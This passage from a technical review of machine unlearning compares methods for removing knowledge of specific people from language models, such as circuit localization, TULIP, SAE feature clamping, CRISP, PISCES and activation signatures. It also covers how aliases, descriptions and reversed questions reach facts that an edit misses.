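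They then fine-tuned Mistral on arithmetic, updating only the 800 components in the original circuit. This worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Limiting the number of trainable components seems to have helped, whichever ones they were.

For unlearning, the researchers compared biological knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the target task and retention as accuracy on general science questions.

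| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biological knowledge | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biological knowledge | Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Original circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit beat random components by about two percentage points on both measures for biological knowledge, and the difference was smaller for induction. Chen and colleagues call the apparent success of localization an "illusion" because researchers mostly test it on knowledge, which depends on MLP layers that change slowly. But facts about a person are that kind of knowledge, so if this explanation is right, the lookup layers are one of the better places to use localization, though a two-point gain is small.

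The researchers also fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the result, then started again from the original model and trained only that circuit. On arithmetic, this clearly beat training the circuit found in the original model. A developer could do the same for unlearning but would have to train twice, and a circuit found this way might just contain the late components that are easiest to suppress. For removing a person, the method would also need to pass a relearning test.

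### A different layer for each answer

All of these methods choose one set of components for everything the model should forget. Kim and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because their grafting experiment showed that the layer by which an answer is settled varies widely between inputs. Their method, TULIP, uses vocabulary projection to find the earliest layer from which the correct token stays on top. There it minimizes

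loss = cos²(h, w)

where h is the normalized vector at that layer and w is the row of the output matrix for the correct token. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles, so that projecting h no longer favors the answer. Training changes only the layers up to that point, and a second term keeps the vectors for retained questions close to their original values at every layer.

On TOFU, Kim and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned Llama 3.1 8B with a model that had never learned about the forgotten authors. They report the test's p-value, which is higher when the two models are harder to tell apart. With 10 authors to forget, TULIP scored 0.89, LUNAR, which steers vectors toward refusals at one fixed layer, scored 0.54, and NPO scored 0.24. With 20 authors, TULIP scored 0.72 and no other method exceeded 0.16. On Llama 3.2 3B with 20 authors, however, LUNAR scored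 0.37 and TULIP 0.16.

The choice of layer seems to account for part of the improvement. Applying TULIP's loss at any single fixed layer worked less well, as did moving it a few layers before or after the estimated point. Applying RMU's loss at TULIP's layers raised RMU's score from 0.088 to 0.394, and the same change raised NPO's score from 0.394 to 0.545. These results come from single runs, and NPO's score varied considerably between runs.

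TULIP does not directly test the lookup hypothesis, because it changes the vector where the model is about to produce the answer, not the one at the person's name. Training can reduce the loss by disrupting attention heads just before the chosen layer, while the early layers still build the same representation of the person. The loss also depends on vocabulary projection, which can miss a fact that the model's later layers can still use.

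TULIP's score with 10 authors fell only from 0.89 to 0.81 on reworded questions and did not fall when the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits, however, lowered the score to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45. The published robustness tests don't include retraining.

### Depth matters more than the exact weights

These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because "location" means different things in them. Causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed, and the results of Hase et al. and Guo et al. agree on this. Lee et al.'s experiment makes it unlikely that a method must find the particular columns holding a fact to stop the model from producing it. Neither finding rules out a benefit from training early layers instead of late ones.

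There is also reason to expect such a benefit, because output-level training can succeed by changing only the last few layers, and freezing them removes that option. Training only the lookup layers may therefore work well mainly because it leaves the last layers unchanged. If so, any selection of early MLP weights should do about as well as a carefully traced one, making careful probing unnecessary. Guo and colleagues' random selections don't test this because they came from the whole model.

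To settle whether the choice of layers matters, researchers could remove one person's facts from three copies of a model, training only the early MLP layers in the first, only the late MLP layers in the second and the whole model in the third. They would use the same loss for all three and tune the other settings separately for each. They would then retrain each copy on some of that person's facts and test it on the rest. A fourth copy, with only a random half of the early MLP weights trained, would show whether choosing layers by depth is enough.

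### Entanglement

Another possible predictor of success is entanglement, or how much the model's processing of the target overlaps with its processing of other things. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, where about 3.7% of the text was about biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During selective gradient masking, biology articles could update only these reserved parts. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles as usual. Depending on the model, they used this procedure for the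 last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

To check that this worked, the researchers averaged each article's last-layer vectors and measured how much biology articles overlapped with the rest. Overlap fell on all three measures as the share of masked training rose, and it changed most between 40% and 60%.

They then made the models unlearn biology, using methods that had no information about which parts were reserved. To compare the models, they measured how much the loss on unrelated articles had risen when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

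| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times |
| Moving the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times |

The direction was the same for all three methods, but the 1.3 figure is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. With RMU, the damage was small in every model, and the model with 20% masked training did as well as the least entangled ones. As expected, the damage was greater on articles about related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than on unrelated articles. Entanglement also increased the damage on related articles for two of the methods, but the results for RMU were less clear.

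The experiment can't fully separate the effect of entanglement from that of location. Selective gradient masking reduces the overlap by concentrating knowledge of biology in a few reserved parts of the model, so the improvement could come from the reduced overlap, the new location, or both. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure may also have altered other properties of the models. They studied a whole field of knowledge in small models, which is very different from removing one novelist among many from Llama.

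The result nevertheless fits the way editing damages a model's knowledge of people with similar keys, as when removing Bruce Lee reduced what a model could recall about Jackie Chan. Before unlearning a known person, a developer could measure this overlap by comparing the vector at the end of the person's name with those of relatives, colleagues and people in the same profession. Facts about the closest people could then replace random Wikipedia facts in the retain set. Nobody appears to have tested whether this overlap predicts the neighbor score for individual people, although RWKU's 200 targets would be enough for a first attempt.

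The amount of processing that the target shares with other people would predict damage to the model's knowledge of those people, but not how completely the target's own facts disappear. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, by Cheng, Chen and colleagues, uses the circuit behind each answer to estimate, before any unlearning, how hard that answer will be to remove. A developer removing a person would need both estimates, because a fact can be easy to suppress and still share much of its processing with facts about someone else.

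## Suppressing a person's features with sparse autoencoders

If some of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the vector at "King" are active only on text about Stephen King, a developer could suppress them and leave the rest of the vector alone, without working out which weights hold the facts. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on text about the target and on other text, and record which features are active.
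2. Choose features that are often active on the target text and rarely active on the other text.
3. Suppress these features while the model runs, or change the weights so that they stay quiet.

Yamashita and colleagues trained away features that mark any name as known. The methods below are designed to find features of the target itself, but most of their tests were on dangerous biology rather than people.

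### Ablating and clamping

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B, using the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B.

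One feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2B was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It was also active on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, mainly on the correct option, A. Whenever the feature's strength f was above zero, the researchers replaced it with a fixed value −c, which is the same as changing the vector x to

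x − (f + c)·d

where d is the feature's direction. Setting c to zero subtracts only what the feature itself contributed. This is ablation, and it had no noticeable effect, because the model still gave A a probability above 99%. A value of −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave more than 99% to option C. Accuracy on unrelated questions held up to −30.

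The feature's strength never exceeded 10.88 on the WMDP text. When its strength is 10, clamping it to −20 subtracts three times its original contribution. As with the Obama neuron, such a large change can cancel contributions from elsewhere in the model, so the effect of clamping doesn't show that this feature carried the fact.

Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, while others stopped the model from answering correctly but caused large side effects. A failure to answer correctly is therefore poor evidence of having found the right feature, unless the model keeps its other knowledge.

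For Gemma 2 2B, they used an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3. They discarded features active on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on text related to bioweapons. Clamping the top 10 worked better than clamping 20 or 50. For the same amount of forgetting, clamping hurt the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but hurt its prediction of ordinary web text less.

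A clamp detects a topic and then pushes the vector in some direction. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by keeping the detection but pushing along a random feature's direction. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B but just as well in Gemma 2B, so clamping in Gemma 2B may do little more than detect biology and disrupt whatever the model computes next.

### Conditional clamping

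Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by intervening less often. Their "Clamp Prime" acts only when a selected feature exceeds a small threshold. They introduced the threshold because features were rarely at exactly zero, even though sparse autoencoders are trained to keep nearly all of them there. When a selected feature exceeds the threshold, their "Refusal Clamp" instead sets a single other feature, labeled as related to refusal, to a large negative value.

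They tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B and combined the results into one score, R_good·(1 − R_bad). R_good is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains on general knowledge, and R_bad is the share that remains on hazardous biology.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
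| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

These are the best settings for each method, and the combined scores are too close to rank the methods. The Refusal Clamp probably doesn't work by making the model refuse. Setting a refusal feature to −500 should, if anything, make refusals less likely, and the clamped model produced gibberish when the researchers tried to extract an answer. Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone with the weights could delete the clamp.

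*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, a system that monitors SAE features without suppressing them. It runs a linear classifier on the features as the model writes, and substitutes "I don't know" when it detects the forbidden subject. On TOFU's invented authors and on WMDP, ARIA balanced forgetting and retention better than methods that change the weights. ARIA is designed to refuse, so all the facts stay in the model.

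Li and colleagues examined the features that caused ARIA's false alarms, and some seemed to reflect the style of the answers in the forget set rather than their subject. A detector trained on biographies of Stephen King could similarly respond to biographies in general.

### What carries over from biology to people

The results for ablation and clamping probably carry over. A fact about a person can also reach the answer by several routes, so subtracting one feature's contribution may have little effect. Clamping the feature to a strongly negative value may work only because it disrupts the model. An experimenter who clamps a feature for King should compare the effect with that of clamping random features that are active on his name.

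The side effects measured in the biology experiments don't predict those of suppressing King's features. Farrell and colleagues checked for damage with questions on American history, geography, computer science and aging, which have little in common with bioweapons. King's nearest neighbors are other horror novelists, whose vectors probably share many of his features. Farrell and colleagues could also choose from the features of a whole field, whereas King may have only a few of his own, or none.

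### Training the features to stay quiet

A developer who releases a model's weights needs a change that nobody can simply switch off. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, fine-tune the model so that the target's features no longer become active. They first take the features that are active on many more tokens of the target text than of related harmless text. From these, they keep the ones with a high ratio

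ρ = (total activation on target text) / (total activation on harmless text)

Training then uses one loss to lower the average strength of these features on the target text. A second loss keeps the model's vectors close to their original values on harmless text, and a third does the same on a few sentences that mention the topic in a harmless way. CRISP trains only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix.

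The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns come from removing hazardous biology and the last two from removing Harry Potter. ELM is an output-level method that makes the model's predictions about the target resemble those for a harmless alternative.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | Harry Potter | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
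| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 34.2% | 61.2% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.5% | 60.6% |

On biology, CRISP removed the most targeted knowledge and preserved the most other knowledge. The Harry Potter results are more mixed. CRISP again removed the most, but RMU produced more fluent text and had the better overall score in Llama, while CRISP had the better overall score in Gemma 2 2B. This test didn't include questions about similar books, so it provides no evidence that CRISP can remove knowledge of one fictional world without affecting knowledge of another.

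CRISP's loss depends on the SAE, which stays fixed while the model changes, so training could lower the loss by moving the information into directions the SAE doesn't detect. Only a relearning test or a newly trained probe could rule this out, but Ashuach and colleagues leave resistance to extraction for future work.

The features can also be misleading. One feature that CRISP selected in Gemma 2 2B was labeled as flowers but was also active on text about viruses copying their genomes. Another, labeled as financial crises, was active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such features could damage knowledge that the harmless text does not cover.

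### Rebuilding the MLP weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edit the weights directly, without training the model. Their method, PISCES, exploits the fact that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of B, its output matrix. An SAE trained on these outputs can therefore split a single column into features too. The method has four steps:

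1. Project each feature's direction onto the vocabulary and select the features whose top or bottom tokens mostly concern the target. Someone then checks the selection by hand, and any feature whose removal harms general knowledge is left out.
2. Run every column of B through the SAE. If M is a chosen feature's highest strength in any column, select the columns where its strength is at least τM.
3. In those columns, replace the feature's strength with −μM.
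4. Rebuild each column from its features and put it back into B.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of μ from 4 to 50. An edited column therefore loses its Harry Potter component and gains a component in the opposite direction, at least four times as strong as the strongest one in the original columns. A model that was never trained on the books would have no such opposite component.

They removed eleven concepts, one at a time. To test relearning, they retrained each edited model on text about the removed concept, after filtering out sentences that might contain answers to the test questions. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

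| Method | Target | Similar topics | General knowledge | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

PISCES and RMU were practically tied before retraining. Retraining then restored nearly everything that RMU had suppressed, but only about two-thirds of the original accuracy after PISCES. ELM, the output-level method, did worst. PISCES therefore resisted retraining better, but the recovery still means that much of the knowledge remained in the weights, unless the model could infer many of the answers from the retraining text. Some of the resistance may also come from the strong negative components, which retraining has to undo first.

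In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy after retraining was 51.5% for PISCES and 52.1% for MEMIT. But MEMIT had already reduced the model's general knowledge to 57% of its original level, compared with 97% for PISCES.

Harry Potter was one of the most successful cases. In Gemma 2 2B, PISCES needed only five features, one of which had top tokens that included "Weasley", "Hogwarts" and "Malfoy". Accuracy on Harry Potter fell to 4.5% of its original level, while accuracy on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, stayed at 78.5%. After retraining, accuracy on Harry Potter returned only to 31.8%. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the edited model answered "Lionel" instead of "Lucius".

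Harry Potter is also an atypical person to remove, because the target was a whole fictional world with its own invented words. Features such as the one for "Weasley" and "Hogwarts" are easy to find by looking at tokens, but a living novelist's vocabulary overlaps with everyone else's. Enrichment also happens in early layers, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that vocabulary projection is less reliable.

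### Activation signatures

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested unlearning on real people without using an SAE. Their main targets were eleven music acts: Ariana Grande, Arijit Singh, Beyoncé, Drake, Ed Sheeran, Eminem, Kanye West, Katy Perry, Michael Jackson, Queen and Taylor Swift. They turned 604 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata into 5,824 prompts, which include direct questions, requests to confirm or explain a fact, and false statements.

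For each act, they recorded the activity of the MLP layers, averaged it over the tokens of each prompt, and standardized it. The activation signature is a difference between two averages:

signature = (mean for prompts about the target) − (mean for other prompts)

Most of the other prompts are about the remaining acts, so Taylor Swift's signature should capture what distinguishes her from other singers. The signatures separated the acts best in the middle and late layers.

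There the researchers inserted what they call a capsule, which weakens the part of the vector that lies along the signature and leaves the rest alone. A gate controls how strongly it acts:

gate = σ(1.6·(z − 3))

Here z is how many standard deviations the vector's position along the signature is above its average. The gate is 4% open at z = 1, half open at z = 3 and 96% open at z = 5.

To make the change permanent, Mahmood and colleagues saved the model's answers with and without the capsule whenever the gate opened. They trained a LoRA with DPO to prefer the answers given with the capsule. Additional losses penalized the original answers and every token of the person's name, and others kept the model stable on unrelated prompts.

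This final stage is output-level training. The signature helps produce the training examples, but none of the losses uses it. The LoRA changes only attention matrices, so the MLP weights, including those in the early lookup layers, stay the same. The researchers didn't compare their method with the same training on ordinary refusals, a comparison that would show whether the signature contributes anything.

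The experiments covered ten models with 3 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Suppression counted as successful if the model named the target in at most 5% of its answers and if the probability of words associated with the target, over the first ten tokens of an answer, was lower than in the original model. Five models met both conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the target's name appeared in 1.1% of answers, and the probability of associated words fell to 5% of its original level. Llama 3B never named the target but failed the second condition, because the probability of associated words tripled.

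The probability of associated words is calculated from the model's output, although Mahmood and colleagues treat it as a sign of what is happening inside the model. This probability also depends heavily on the settings. With a gate threshold of 2.5 and a steeper gate, its average rose from 0.06 times the original level to 9.8 times.

A more direct measure is how well the signature still separates the target from other people after training. In two runs with the standard gate, this separation (Cohen's d, the difference between the group means in standard deviations) fell from 0.82 to 0.60 in one and 0.67 in the other, so training weakened the signature but left most of it in place.

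### Testing without the name

The study's most useful part tests whether a person stays removed when the prompt doesn't use their usual name. The researchers gave 1,474 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. They counted the person as recovered if the answer contained the person's name, an alias, or at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave associated tokens an average probability of at least 0.02.

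| Type of prompt | Recovered before | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a profile of the target | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Uses only an alias, such as "T. Swift" | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| Uses only a description | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| Gives clues, such as songs or collaborators | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Masks the name | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| Presses the model to answer | 69.7% | 34.1% |
| Builds up clues over a conversation | 41.9% | 23.5% |
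| Asks for an answer in another language | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| Mixes a clue with a question about someone else | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| All prompts | 63.9% | 20.2% |

OPT-OUT, the best of four other methods, reached only 54.4% overall. A separate audit used 750 prompts containing aliases, descriptions, clues or masked names, including some that mixed a clue with another request. One prompt described a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady and asked which public facts would identify him. When the prompt didn't include the target's usual name, answers named the target 7% of the time, down from 31%.

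The method clearly affects more than the exact name. But many of these prompts invite the name as the answer, and the training directly penalized the name, so a model could still identify the rapper as Eminem and not output his name. Asking whether he was born before 1980 would be a better test, because the training didn't penalize "yes" or "no".

The model may also have become reluctant to discuss pop musicians in general. Mahmood and colleagues report that the intervention sometimes suppressed related musicians who were not targets. In another experiment, they removed ten public figures in two groups of five. Removing the first group, which included Barack Obama and Stephen Hawking, reduced how often the model named people in the second group from 80% to 57%. For Angelina Jolie, who was not yet a target, the rate fell from 83% to 33%. Another passage in the paper describes the second group's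 rate after the first removal as near zero, which would mean even more damage.

Four of the singers are also in RWKU, whose questions other researchers wrote, and the forgetting was much weaker there. Overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on direct questions and from 0.79 to 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Taylor Swift, overlap on the fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 0.90 to 0.80. Han and colleagues' edits to MLP weights produced much more forgetting on RWKU, but with different people and a different version of Llama.

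The researchers say they weakened the representation but don't claim to have proved it was deleted. They report no relearning test, which matters more because the MLP weights didn't change.

### Does the person have a feature?

A signature can be calculated for anyone the model knows, but an SAE may have no feature for a given person. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured what share of real people have one. Some very famous people do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features specific to Michael Jordan. But an SAE with 16,000 features per layer also has to represent grammar, topics and everything else in ordinary text, so it cannot have a separate feature for every person the model knows.

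The way SAEs learn makes obscure people especially likely to be left out. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, write the error that an SAE tries to reduce, under simplifying assumptions, as

error = Σ E_j·(1 − C_j)

E_j is the energy of concept j, meaning how much it contributes on average to the size of the model's vectors, and C_j is the share of that energy the SAE captures. A rarely mentioned person contributes very little. In a Qwen model trained on TOFU's invented authors, researchers removed the background directions from text about the authors to be forgotten. The three main directions in background text had 329 times as much energy as the three main directions that remained. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background energy reduces the error over three times as much as capturing everything specific to those authors.

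A little-known horror novelist from Maine might have no feature of their own and appear only as a combination of features for novelists, horror and Maine. Suppressing those features would also affect how the model represents everyone else who shares them. A detector could still recognize the combination, as ARIA's classifier does with its many features, but it would have to trigger a refusal or some other disruption because there would be no separate component to remove.

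PISCES had a similar problem with uranium. All seven features it found represented nuclear topics in general, and the model kept 37% of its original accuracy on uranium. For a person, the closest feature might represent their band, family or profession. Across the eleven concepts, the model also tended to lose more general knowledge when PISCES removed more features (correlation −0.64).

Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction error. An SAE never rebuilds a vector exactly, so each rebuilt column of B differs slightly from the original, including in parts unrelated to the target. Zehavi and colleagues found that replacing a model's running vectors with the SAE's reconstructions harmed its other knowledge even before they removed any features. They avoid this by subtracting only the chosen features from the original vector. PISCES could probably do the same with the columns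 of B.

Zehavi and colleagues mainly propose training a new SAE for the people to be removed. Their method, SCALPEL, rewrites the facts about each author in many forms, including biographies, questions and translations into other languages and back. An extra loss makes the SAE's features similar across texts about the same author and different from those for background text. They measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activation on text about the author by its average on background text.

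| SAE | Average selectivity of the best five features |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.9 |
| With the extra loss | 4.0 |
| SCALPEL, which also keeps shared features separate | 24.5 |

A feature with a selectivity of 1.9 is 53% as active on background text as on text about the author, compared with 4% for a feature with a selectivity of 24.5. Suppressing the standard SAE's features considerably reduced the model's usefulness, while SCALPEL was competitive with RMU and with gradient ascent plus a retain term.

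The tests covered only invented authors, in models with up to about 2 billion weights. SCALPEL is also a filter that leaves the weights unchanged. It works four layers before the output, long after the model has built its representation of the name. To use it for an obscure real person, a developer would first have to collect the facts the person wants removed and write them out in dozens of ways.

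## Reaching the person by alias, description or reversed question

Most removal methods start from the person's name. ROME, MEMIT and CAE compute their keys at the last token of the name, and training examples usually contain the name. But people can ask about someone without using that name. The table shows four ways to reach the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, who was born Thomas Cruise Mapother IV.

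| Route | Unfinished sentence | Answer | Where the lookup starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name | "Tom Cruise's mother is" | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | "Cruise" |
| Alias | "Thomas Mapother's mother is" | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | "Mapother" |
| Description | "The mother of the lead actor in Top Gun is" | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | "Gun" |
| Reversed question | "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" | Tom Cruise | "Pfeiffer" |

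When a question about Tom Cruise's mother uses his name, the early MLP layers add facts about him at "Cruise", and later attention heads copy his mother's name to the end of the sentence. An edit keyed to "Cruise" interrupts this process where the MLP layers add the facts.

The alias and the name start as different tokens, but if the model has learned that both belong to one man, its first few layers may turn them into similar vectors. An edit in a later layer would then work for both. If the vectors become similar only after the edited layers, the edit will largely miss the alias. The edit also affects an alias and a different person equally if their keys are equally similar to the target's. In the two-neuron example, a pen name of King's with the same key as the horror novelist would receive only as much of ROME's change as the novelist did.

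The description needs two lookups, first from the film to its star and then from the star to his mother. By the time the model has identified the star as Tom Cruise, its computation may already be past the early layers that hold facts about him. An edit to those layers would then not affect the second lookup, but the model would also struggle to answer unless later layers held the same facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues found this kind of failure with newly learned facts.

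A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, can avoid the problem by writing "Tom Cruise" in those steps. The written name then passes through every layer, so the second lookup becomes a plain-name lookup. An edit keyed to "Cruise" could still keep the model from naming his mother, but its output would already show whom the description fits.

To answer the reversed question, the model looks up Pfeiffer, and "Tom Cruise" is one of the facts it finds. It doesn't need to look up Cruise, so an edit keyed to "Cruise" should leave this route intact.

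### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They put the name first in 30 facts and the description first in another 30, and worded each fact in 30 ways. They also included other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences are reversible.

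| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers trained the model on facts that put the name before the description, then gave it the description and tested for the name. The right name was no more probable than a random one, so the model had not learned the reverse even weakly. Changing the model's size or using more data made no difference. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the failure is in recalling the fact from the weights.

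Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they used the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs to ask for each parent's child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

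The explanation Berglund and colleagues suggest is that training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" changes the model's representation of Cruise so that it predicts her name. The loss doesn't reward changing her representation to predict his name, though that would be sensible too. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, where training to make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" less likely after his name doesn't directly reward changing what follows hers.

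The reversal curse could make removal easier, since a fact that the model knows in only one direction has to be removed only once. But text about famous people often gives the same fact in both orders, and the model may then learn two separate links. It is more likely to know rarer facts in only one direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say the curse persists after trillions of words of training because most things are mentioned rarely.

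### Whether the two directions share a representation

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had overcome the reversal curse. These models learned by filling in hidden words, so they sometimes had to predict the name at the start of a fact from the rest of it. On the invented celebrities, a BERT model answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and a Gemma 3 model 45.0%. When the researchers never hid that name, both models' accuracy fell to 0%.

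They then compared the MLP activations for 20 facts with those for the same facts reversed, and found them far apart. A linear probe also had trouble distinguishing pairs made up of a fact and its reverse from pairs made up of that fact and certain other facts. The researchers conclude that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. If Llama stores facts about real people in the same way, an unlearning method has to remove both entries. However, most of these facts were made up and learned in fine-tuning, and a linear probe can't rule out a more complicated connection between the two directions.

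Editing is similarly one-directional. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, inserted false facts into several models, for example that Paris is the capital of England. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit. On reversed questions, such as what the capital of England is, it gave the new answer only 0.88% of the time. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt reached 51.78%.

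This is indirect evidence about removal, which depends on whether the old link from France to Paris is gone. The reversed questions test whether the edit created a new link from England to Paris. An edit that doesn't create the new reverse link probably leaves the old one in place too, but the 0.88% figure doesn't measure that.

Later work suggests that the reversal curse isn't inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data so that a billion-weight model answered half of the reversed questions, up from almost none. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on synthetic networks of relations could infer reversed facts, and that editing a fact in one direction then also changed it in the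 other. In such a model, removing "A is B" might well remove "B is A", but there is no evidence yet that models trained on ordinary text represent real people this way.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in a statement of the form "A is B" doesn't always produce a valid question. "Stephen King is a novelist" can't be turned into a question whose only correct answer is King, so a reversed test of removal should use facts that identify him.

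### RWKU results by type of question

RWKU tests reversed questions and aliases. Jin and colleagues found that reversed questions were among the four most effective types of adversarial prompt for drawing out supposedly forgotten facts, along with multiple-choice questions, prompts with an added instruction to answer, and prompts ending in an encouraging phrase.

The effect of refusal tuning also depends on whether the prompt is a question or a sentence to complete. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to refuse questions but could still complete most of the sentences.

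Han and colleagues report the edited model's results separately for each type of question. The table shows how much of the original model's score remained, so lower is better.

| Type of question | Llama 3, AlphaEdit | Llama 3, MEMIT | Llama 3, CAE | Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit | Llama 3.1, MEMIT | Llama 3.1, CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 79% | 22% | 13% | 67% | 22% | 14% |
| Alias or other synonym | 99% | 42% | 12% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
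| Reversed | 96% | 54% | 34% | 93% | 53% | 28% |

All three methods removed less on reversed questions than on direct ones, as expected from the mechanism, and AlphaEdit had almost no effect on the reversed ones. The methods also had difficulty with multiple-choice questions. MEMIT's score on these rose from 0.759 to 0.818 in Llama 3, perhaps because the model only has to recognize the right answer among the options.

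Han and colleagues report that CAE does worse when a question doesn't mention the person's name, giving synonyms as an example. Their figures support this for Llama 3.1, where twice as much of the score remained with synonyms as with direct questions, but in Llama 3 there was practically no difference. The synonym questions are an imperfect test of aliases because some of them change words other than the person's name, for example by abbreviating a place name.

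Some entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B respond to several forms of a name, so an edit after those neurons could affect all of a person's aliases at once. But such cells are less reliable in other model families, and different spellings of "Barack Obama" are a much easier case than a birth name or pen name, which may share no words with the usual name.

The large drop that CAE caused on reversed questions is harder to explain. CAE changed only what the MLP layers store under the person's own keys, yet the score fell by about two-thirds in Llama 3. Part of the drop may come from damage to similar keys, such as those for King's books. The edited model may also have become more likely to answer "I don't know" to any question. Asking reversed questions whose answers are other people would show how much of the drop is specific to the target.

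### ShadowBench

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests descriptions more thoroughly. Each question describes an unnamed person, and the model has to choose which of four other facts is about the same person. One question describes the founder of the spaceflight company Blue Origin, and the correct option describes the former chief executive of Amazon. A model can answer it by working out that both are Jeff Bezos.

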